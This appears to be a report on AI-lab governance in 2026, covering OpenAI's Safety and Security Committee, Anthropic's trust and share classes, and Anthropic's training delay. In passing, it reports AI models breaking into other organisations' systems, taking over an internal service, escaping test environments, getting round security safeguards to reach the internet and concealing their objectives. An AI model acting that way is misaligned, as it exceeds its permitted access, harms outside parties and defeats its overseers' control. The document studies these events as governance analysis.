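Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September, after OpenAI had restarted its largest run and approved Astra's safeguards, so he probably had no formal part in either decision. In his statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He called these estimates subjective and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to make the risk acceptable. He also wrote that other members of the SSC took the problem seriously.

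His appointment gives the committee another expert who can question OpenAI's researchers on technical grounds, although he can press executives only about problems he knows about. The appointment does not show how the committee would have voted in August.

Two weeks later, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He added that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train models without a strong case that humans would stay in control of them.

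The first half of the promise has some support, since OpenAI had paused part of its training that summer. It is hard to hold Altman to the second half because he did not say what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last or who would decide when it ended. His standard is also stricter than OpenAI's practice, since the company went on training advanced models after a member of its own safety committee had just estimated a 4% risk within a year. Christiano's figure covers the whole industry, so Altman could argue that OpenAI's own models met the standard, but he would need to publish the case for each one.

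Nobody outside OpenAI can directly enforce this promise, as with its promise of computing power for the Superalignment team. The SSC could turn it into a rule by specifying which test results would stop a run and requiring its own approval to restart. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop and restart runs, but has not announced what role the committee will have.

### Did the SSC fail?

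In its September review, Not For Private Gain argued that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable, and questioned whether the SSC was exercising robust oversight. It cited the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, the lack of monitoring on the evaluations, and an OpenAI employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while." It acknowledged that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but considered OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

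The evidence against OpenAI's management is strong, because the company agrees that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. There is much less evidence about the committee.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it | What OpenAI has disclosed about the SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | No known action on the first signs | Unclear; an unnamed team saw them | Nothing |
| 27 June | Let the evaluation continue | On-call response staff | Nothing |
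| 7 July | Resume cybersecurity evaluations | Not disclosed | Nothing |
| 20–21 July | Stop the evaluation and disclose the incident | Not disclosed; response teams reported to executives | It was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on new controls |
| Late July to August | Pause some training and evaluation | Not disclosed | The briefings covered the controls' effects; no mention of a vote |
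| 28 August | Restart the largest run | Not disclosed | No mention of approval |
| 1 September | Judge Astra's safeguards sufficient for release | Altman or his designee, if OpenAI followed its framework | No mention of approval |

The briefings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had begun by 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) mentioned them in its first public statement and described the new controls as coming "at the cost of research velocity." The committee therefore knew about the slowdown and some of its effects while it was happening. It is not public whether the committee asked for the pause, wanted a longer one or was only told about it.

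The pause shows that OpenAI could stop valuable work and accept a delay, which counts against the claim that commercial pressure always prevails there. But executives had several reasons to pause without pressure from the SSC. Their models had just attacked another company, their research systems were insecure, and state officials were asking questions. The pause is therefore weak evidence that the committee's oversight worked, and it came too late to excuse the decisions in June and July.

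The SSC's supervision of the investigation is also awkward, because investigators needed to establish whether anyone had warned the committee before 20 July, and it had an interest in the answer. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the models' behaviour but did not review the company's chain of command. OpenAI left the question of how it had handled early warnings to a separate internal review, which was still under way when it published the technical report.

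The SSC failed badly if it knew in early July that models had taken over an internal service and did not object when testing resumed. If it did not know, the reporting system failed. A committee of part-time directors cannot examine every alert, so it would be unreasonable to blame its members for missing the one on 27 June. The takeover discovered on 5 July was much more serious, and OpenAI had two days to tell the committee before testing resumed.

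Under Delaware's duty of oversight, OpenAI's directors are in a much better position than Blue Bell's were, because OpenAI has a safety committee (the SSC) and a procedure for reviewing models. The SSC's members would find a second, similar incident harder to explain, because they now know that a warning can reach the on-call staff and go no further. OpenAI could require staff to notify Kolter within 24 hours whenever a model escapes its test environment, and to get the SSC's consent before resuming the test. This rule would be a small burden compared with the pause.

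## Who controls Anthropic's board after its stock market listing

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and have no financial stake in the company. The trust is the main outside check on Anthropic, but it acts indirectly, through the directors, who supervise the chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a model's release itself. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven co-founders received a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, so they can win most votes other than those for the directors the trustees elect.

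### How the trust came to elect a majority

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company described five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's charter gave the trust a special class of shares, called Class T stock, with the power to elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors it could elect would rise as Anthropic reached certain dates and fundraising totals, and the trust was due to be able to elect a majority of the board by 2027.

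The trust's designers gave stockholders a way to correct it. Their article *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. It also says that Anthropic regarded the trust as a "modest experiment".

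Critics doubted that a trust with this weakness could restrain anyone. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stockholders might be able to overrule or abolish it on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. A follow-up post in 2024, *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, found the thresholds for changing the charter's provisions on the trust. Either of these majorities was enough:

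- a set proportion of the founders' voting stock, at least 50% of the Series A preferred stock (from an early funding round) and at least 75% of the votes of the other preferred stock
- at least 85% of all general votes, leaving out the trust's own

The trust's defenders had to block both routes to save it. Founders with more than 15% of the general votes could have blocked both on their own, because the first route also needed their consent.

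By the autumn of 2026, the charter no longer contained any provision for stockholders to override the trust, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. The writer inferred that any way of abolishing the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished in early October. That would fit a law paper's view, reported by Fortune (2026) in June, that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust.

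By February 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. In April it filled the last of these seats with Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. The other three were held by Chris Liddell, Jay Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

The trust's majority on the board lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, so the trust went more than four months without the majority it was entitled to. That left three directors in the trust's seats and three others. The common stockholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and the preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

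The tie-breaking vote helped Amodei most when he needed the board's approval. If the directors split three to three over a budget he had proposed, he could pass it himself. The vote mattered less when other directors wanted to undo something he had already done, because a tied motion normally fails anyway.

### What the trustees can know and do

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the rules for choosing trustees in the final prospectus. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. This gives the committee a chance to object, but the trustees don't need its consent. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

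Four of the five trustee positions were filled when Anthropic listed its shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of the four is known mainly for research on AI safety. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it said the trustees were independent of its management and investors and held no equity in the company.

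The trustees also have some rights to information. Under the charter before the listing, Anthropic had to notify them in advance of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. This gave them time to ask the directors to intervene. Moving chips from one Anthropic team to another does not change who holds them, so the trustees might hear of it only from a director or an employee.

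Reports differ on what the trustees can do with such information. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and reported that it could stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that Anthropic's share registration filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The filing is the better evidence, so the trustees must rely mainly on the directors they elect to stop a decision.

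The trustees could not order a training run stopped, for example, but they could advise the directors to stop it and could replace any Class T directors who refused. That might work within days if the trustees had suitable candidates ready, but the long vacancy after Kreps's resignation suggests that they don't always.

The trustees can also criticise the company in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and Anthropic plans to publish one of these reports every year. A yearly commentary is too slow for an emergency, but executives might act differently if they expect the trustees to write about their decisions later.

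### The five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, including about $2 billion of shares that existing stockholders sold. Anthropic also sold about $26 billion of non-voting stock privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

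Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock. Zinner uses the final prospectus (Form 424B4) to report how many directors each group elects.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT, one share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
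| F | The co-founders' company, one share | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other three directors | None |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The other 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |

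According to the cover of Anthropic's October *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to authorise Class E stock upon completing the offering. In the November version, it planned to do so immediately before completion, so that employees' voting rights would be in place before the public became stockholders.

The final prospectus also requires additional approval to fill one of the trust's four seats. If the founders or their allies on the board control that approval, the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven seats, one short of a majority.

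#### The founders' share

The Class F share belongs to a company owned by Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. In *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, Dina (2026) noted that another co-founder, Ben Mann, was not in the group. Anthropic told Dina that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder."

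Even if every Class A stockholder votes against the founders, the founders win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A holders generally could not affect the result of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote." Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' majority.

The seven co-founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. Each had about 240 million Class A shares in October, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund had 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, which implies that each co-founder held about 1.4% and all seven together held about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they did so and nothing else changed, they would own about 2% of Anthropic and keep 50.1% of the general votes.

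The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's stake somewhat higher, at about 2%, and called it one of the smallest held by any founder-chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that he also votes the shares of two charities.

A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share, so while all seven remain, Amodei needs the support of three of the other six. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, personally has most of the votes at Meta. If Anthropic's founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the public stockholders in effect decide the matter.

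The founders lose these votes if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date.

The listing also changed who elects the directors outside the trust's control. Previously, preferred stockholders elected one and common stockholders elected two. The founders, who hold a majority of the general vote, now elect all three. Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, although the founders cannot elect most of its directors.

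### How founders and employees can override the trust

The founders cannot abolish the trust with the Class F share alone. Under section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, a company's board must normally approve a charter amendment before the stockholders vote on it. Holders of a class of stock also vote separately on any change that would harm that class's rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so under these default rules it could block such a change.

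Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. Popular AI describes Class E as giving employees a vote on "specified protections", which fits this reading. To overrule the trust, the founders would have to agree among themselves and then persuade enough employees.

The strength of this check depends on how large a majority of employees the founders need and on whether employees would oppose them. OpenAI's experience suggests employees might not, since 95% of its staff threatened to quit in support of Altman in 2023. If Anthropic's employees backed their founders as strongly, and each had an equal vote, the founders would meet any employee threshold up to 95%.

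An override would be harder if it also required a supermajority of general votes. The table shows how much support the founders would need from Class A holders under different thresholds. These thresholds are examples, not Anthropic's current rules, though the 85% figure comes from the charter described in 2024.

| General votes required | Votes the founders would need beyond Class F's 50.1% | Share of Class A votes needed |
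|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | None | None |
| Two-thirds | 16.6 percentage points | 33% |
| 75% | 24.9 percentage points | 50% |
| 85% | 34.9 percentage points | 70% |

The founders' Class A shares would provide some of this support. Outside investors could not meet any of these thresholds without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9%. If the override depends on founders and employees, the listing has moved the decision about the trust's future from investors towards people who work at Anthropic.

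Employees are closer to the company's safety work than most investors, and many would probably notice if executives neglected it. But those who own Anthropic stock also benefit when its price rises, so they may have less reason to defend the trust when its directors want to spend money on safety or delay a profitable product.

### A dispute over compute

In November 2026, Amodei delayed a training run and moved staff to safety work. Suppose that in 2027 he shifts resources the other way, moving 50,000 chips from safety research to a product that is losing customers to a rival. At $2 per chip-hour, their use is worth $2.4 million a day. The four Class T directors want the chips returned, but all seven founders support the transfer.

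#### The directors' order

The trustees cannot order the chips returned, so the Class T directors have to call a board meeting. Four of the seven directors make a quorum under Delaware's default rules, so the other three cannot block the meeting by staying away. The four Class T directors vote to return the chips, and Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the third director vote against. The order passes, and Dario Amodei must obey it as an officer of the company.

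A stockholder who sued over the order would probably lose, because the Class T directors could argue that safety research serves Anthropic's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. They would also have to consider the cost to stockholders, which OpenAI's directors do not have to do on safety issues.

#### The founders' reply

The founders cannot use their 50.1% to cancel the order, because stockholders have no right to run the business. They can replace the three directors they elect, but this would leave the vote at four to three. A disagreement about chips is not misconduct, so they generally cannot remove the Class T directors over it, because the right to remove those directors without cause belongs to the trust.

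If Amodei delayed or refused, the same four directors could dismiss him as chief executive. He would probably remain a director, because the founders could keep electing him. The board would then need someone willing to run the company against the founders' wishes, and enough employees willing to work for that person. OpenAI's board lost its dispute with Altman at this stage, even though nobody could outvote it.

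It would be simpler for the founders if Amodei persuaded one of the four Class T directors to switch sides, since those directors need all four votes to prevail. The founders could also ask the trustees to replace a director. The trustees have no shares at stake, but they may find it hard to judge a dispute about chip schedules between a chief executive they know and directors who meet a few times a year.

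#### The override

If persuasion failed, the founders could ask the employees to help them override the trust. This would work only if Anthropic's documents let them bypass the board, as Mowshowitz's conclusion implies. If the board had to propose the change, the Class T directors could vote against it.

If the override takes six weeks, the directors' order stands in the meantime, and the safety researchers use chips worth about $101 million. If the employees then vote with the founders and the trust loses its right to elect directors, the founders could use their majority to elect a new board, which could return the chips to product work. Either side could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide whether the override was valid and who the rightful directors were.

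#### The same dispute with an empty seat

With only three Class T directors, as in October 2026, the board would instead split three to three, so the motion to return the chips would fail and the transfer would stand. The founders would not need the employees, the Class F share or a tie-breaking vote. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of all seats, including vacant ones, so the three Class T directors could not hold a valid meeting if the others stayed away.

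Keeping all four seats filled is therefore as important to the trust as any clause in the charter. The trustees could choose a reserve candidate for each seat. If filling a seat requires someone else's approval, they should try to get it for the reserve candidate before a dispute begins.

### Protection from investors

There is a strong case that the structure protects Anthropic's mission from investors. Public stockholders cannot elect a single director over the founders' opposition, even if they all vote together. Ordinary shareholders can neither elect nor remove the Class T directors, so these directors can approve an expensive delay without fearing that investors will vote them off the board. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the founders' extra votes were also meant to provide protection from outside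 shareholders.

Amazon and Google, the largest outside holders, have no general voting rights because they hold Class N shares. According to the final prospectus, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% after the listing and the private sale, before the underwriters' extra shares slightly diluted both stakes. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes, but the founders keep 50.1% of the vote.

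These companies can still influence Anthropic through contracts. Zinner reports that suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw financing, which delivery milestones release payments and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Such a condition would give executives a reason to favour products over safety research when chips are scarce. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic.

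Anthropic is much better placed to resist such pressure than Stability AI was. Its contracts required payments of about $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, and it expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, enough by itself to cover about 20 months of payments at that rate. But its commitments totaled roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, so it will probably need its suppliers' cooperation and much more revenue.

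The listing made it easier for investors to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. They now need shares worth $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price. Before the listing, they needed a 2% stake, which was worth $19.3 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Even a weak suit could take up the directors' time and require them to spend money.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on Anthropic's governance. Investors without a majority can still sell their shares, and a fall in the share price would make it more expensive to raise money and reduce the wealth of employees who own stock. The structure prevents investors from dismissing the directors, but the directors still have to consider how investors will react.

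### The founders' advantage

The structure offers less protection from the founders. Mowshowitz expects them to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and describes the LTBT as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support that description, although their experience in central banking, national security or global health may help them choose capable directors.

The founders also have advantages that do not depend on votes. Amodei runs the company and his sister chairs the board. They know which teams have chips and which experiments are behind schedule, while outside directors depend largely on management for that information. There is no public sign that the Class T directors have ever overruled Amodei. This could mean that he has listened to them, that they agree with him or that they are told too little to object.

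The trust still has power. Four determined directors could reverse a transfer of compute within days or dismiss the chief executive, and the founders could not stop them with the Class F share alone. The trust is also separate from the board it elects, whereas most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit sit on the board they supervise.

The main weakness appears in a long dispute. The trust's directors can win the first vote, but the founders can then appeal to employees, who work with them every day and may know little about the trustees. If Anthropic's staff trust Amodei more than they trust the directors opposing him, the override gives staff a legal way to end the dispute in his favour, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get the same result.

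The trust could become more powerful as founders leave, because five departures would be enough to end the Class F share. Public stockholders would then gain real influence over the three seats the founders now control, but the Class T directors would still have a majority.

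## Anthropic's decision to delay training and move staff to safety work

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced that the company had delayed building its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also announced a transfer of staff to safety work and proposed federal legislation. By his account, no incident had forced the decision. He therefore had time to consult Anthropic's directors, which a chief executive responding to an intrusion or a cash shortage may not have.

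### What stopped and what continued

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January so that it had time to protect the model's weights better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a model, and it uses a great deal of compute for weeks or months. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

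| Activity | What Anthropic did | When the change ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next model | Moved the start from November to January | After at least six weeks |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it | When filters against misuse improve |
| Using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Added a waiting period | 14 days after training |
| Model development by more than 100 technical employees | Began moving them to safety and security work | No public end date |
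| Smaller-scale research | Continued it | Not applicable |
| Current Claude models | Kept them available | Not applicable |

Capabilities research aims to make future models more powerful. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the 14-day wait is an experiment and applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model can be used to help build the next one, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter as long.

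The pause in general release does not stop Anthropic from using a new model internally. Once the 14 days are over, its researchers can use the unreleased model to develop its successor. Customers can keep using the existing models during the pause, as *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that dozens of technical employees had already moved in recent months to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were now following them. This second group alone is at least four times the size of OpenAI's former Superalignment team. A shortage of compute held that team back, and there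 is no public figure for how much compute the transferred Anthropic staff will get.

It is also unclear what happened to the chips that pretraining would have used. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key paragraph of the essay on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a reader asked whether the delay was real. The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its compute for their later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Nothing public rules this out, but it would not explain the staff transfer, which takes people away from those later stages too.

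### Who made the decision

In the paragraph that StanislavKrym posted, Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" that the next generation of models would require a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. He did not identify "we" there or mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). News reports attributed the decision to Amodei or to the company. His sister Daniela chairs the board, so presumably at least two of the seven directors knew beforehand. There is no public evidence that the board voted or that anyone notified the trustees.

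Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, has mainly governed decisions to go ahead. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the LTBT, but they did not need approval from either. The board had to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the LTBT. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and there is no public sign that the current version gives the directors or the trustees a vote on when pretraining starts.

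Anthropic's securities filings support the same conclusion. In October, the company described the trust as having power over who sits on the board, not over daily management. Before the listing, the trustees could expect advance notice of steps such as transferring a model, but not of delaying one.

Amodei may therefore not have needed anyone's permission. Scheduling a training run and assigning engineers are ordinary management decisions, and the board could have reversed either one. It had little reason to, since Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI. But if Amodei didn't need permission to delay training, he probably doesn't need it to end the delay.

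### Pressure from staff and critics

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was more a source of political support for Amodei to slow down than an ultimatum, unlike the 2023 letter in which OpenAI's staff threatened their own board with mass resignation.

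In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must improve their models more slowly. The same month, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported the resignation in its newsletter.

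The criticism grew in November. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Days before Anthropic's market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

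On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

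The Axios report probably did not cause the delay. Amodei had called for slower progress two months earlier, and the first staff transfers came before the report. His denial that an incident prompted the decision is compatible with what the employees said. He ruled out "any safety or security incidents" and any credible concern that one had occurred, but conceded that the company's existing standards were not good enough for the next model.

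Staff can influence a chief executive without threatening to leave. Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to name that practice to the companies they turned down. Such a company loses some of its appeal to recruits if its own researchers start calling it reckless. That gave Amodei a commercial reason to act, alongside whatever he believed about the danger. He also had a political reason, because according to Lotz, calls for new restrictions on AI were building in Washington.

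### The rise in the share price

Anthropic's share price rose, although its new public stockholders might have objected to a delay. The stock had closed at $88.91 on 20 November, its second day of trading, according to Zinner. On 30 November it gained $14.57, or 15.9%, and closed at $106.45, ABC News reported. That was 28% above the $83 offering price. Based on the October share count, the day's rise added roughly $250 billion to Anthropic's value and about $3.5 billion to each co-founder's holding.

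One day's share price is not enough to show that investors rewarded caution. The stock had traded on only six earlier days, so nobody knew how much it normally moved. According to Nolan, rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours and some experts thought them overblown, but investors who believed them might have bought shares for that reason alone. Others may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful.

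The timing of the gain also allows other explanations. The shares were up about 7% when the market opened, so more than half of the gain came later. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay that day proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. If investors thought OpenAI would also slow down, they had less reason to worry that Anthropic would fall behind.

The share price is some evidence that a listed company can announce a short delay without a sell-off. It does not show how investors would respond to a year-long delay, or to a delay while Anthropic was losing customers. However they responded, investors could not have voted Amodei out.

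Amodei did not give the date of the decision, which could matter legally. If the delay is exactly six weeks and pretraining now starts in January, it was originally due on 20 November or later, just after the listing. Anthropic may therefore have decided on the delay before it sold its shares. A company selling stock must disclose facts important to investors, and the postponement might be one. But anyone who had paid $83 and still held the shares on 30 November had made money, so they would find it hard to claim damages.

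### Six weeks for Anthropic, three days for the world

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. By METR's estimate, Anthropic also made about as much progress on well-specified tasks in six weeks in late 2026 as it had in twelve weeks a year earlier.

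The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

These two assessments are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose Anthropic would have built the first model with some dangerous ability, ten days before a rival. If Anthropic delays for 42 days and the rival carries on, that ability arrives only ten days later. If the rival was going to be first anyway, the delay may not postpone it at all. Anthropic bears the full commercial cost in both cases. Continuing other research during the delay would reduce the delay's effect further, since Anthropic could make up some of the lost time once pretraining begins.

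The delay might hurt Anthropic's business less than Amodei implied. Lotz reported that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post thought OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about the same amount. If so, Anthropic gave up little of its lead over its closest competitor.

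The forecasters' estimate covers only the delay in training, not what the transferred employees might achieve. A hundred people provide about 12 person-years of work in six weeks, or 100 if they stay for a year. The transfer could therefore do more for safety than the delay, if the work is useful and Anthropic does not move people back when a product falls behind.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts the strategy behind both measures. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz replies that a company that stays in the lead to set an example also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner, and that the example Anthropic sets is "still woefully inadequate". On this view, a delay of a few weeks makes up for only a little of the years of acceleration. Amodei concedes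 that being ahead speeds up the field, so they disagree mainly about whether the safer practices justify the acceleration.

### What Anthropic had told investors

A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that controlling the pace of frontier AI development was "not something they will do on their own." As he read it, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but would accept the other measures only if they applied across the industry. He also thought that Anthropic was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement because it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise.

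The November delay went further than that. Anthropic slowed one part of its work without waiting for a law or an agreement with competitors, and the 14-day wait briefly interrupts the process that Mowshowitz identified as its business plan. But neither measure is a decision to slow down alone for long. In the essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In its February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had also loosened an earlier commitment to halt training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short.

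The prospectus also contains a good argument for the delay. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model used inside the company could corrupt that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Anthropic added that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure their alignment. Improving alignment and security before pretraining might reduce these internal dangers, which holding back a public release would not address.

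Such warnings also help the directors. A stockholder who sued over the cost of the delay would have bought shares in a public benefit corporation that had warned that its own technology could lead to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The directors could argue that six weeks of precaution was a modest response to those risks.

### Ending the delay early

Suppose a rival releases a much better model in mid-December and Amodei wants to begin pretraining at once. Neither a contract with the public nor any law requires him to wait until January. He has proposed legislation that would block the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match, but Congress has not passed it.

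Starting training secretly would be risky. Hundreds of employees could probably notice a large pretraining run, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected someone to blow the whistle, and another thought Amodei would not sacrifice the company's reputation for so small a gain. The listing adds a legal deterrent, because investors who bought shares after the announcement could sue for fraud if Anthropic had knowingly misled them about the delay and the price fell when the truth came out.

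None of this would prevent Amodei from openly changing the plan. He could announce that the security work had gone faster than expected and that the next model now met the higher standard. Anthropic judges for itself whether its progress is satisfactory, so outsiders would struggle to contradict him. The pressure to restart training would be greatest when a competitor was pulling ahead, which is also when an independent judgement would be most useful.

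Karpf (2026) raised this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September, before there was any delay to enforce. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a chief executive who believes his company is the most careful one has a reason to restart early if waiting would let a less careful rival get ahead.

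The four directors in the trust's seats could order the delay to continue if all four seats were filled and they agreed. But they would first have to hear of the restart, and they could not undo a theft of the model's weights, one of the harms Amodei wanted to guard against. The board could address both problems by resolving before January that pretraining may not begin until the board has seen the security and alignment results and voted on them. If the directors needed two days to meet, that would add less than 5% to a six-week delay.

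## The Ben & Jerry's dispute and the case for and against insulated directors

Anthropic's directors could extend the training delay without fearing that public investors would vote them out, and OpenAI's directors are nearly as secure. Legal scholars disagree about whether insulated directors, whom ordinary shareholders cannot elect or remove, are a safeguard or a danger, and much of their debate concerns the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

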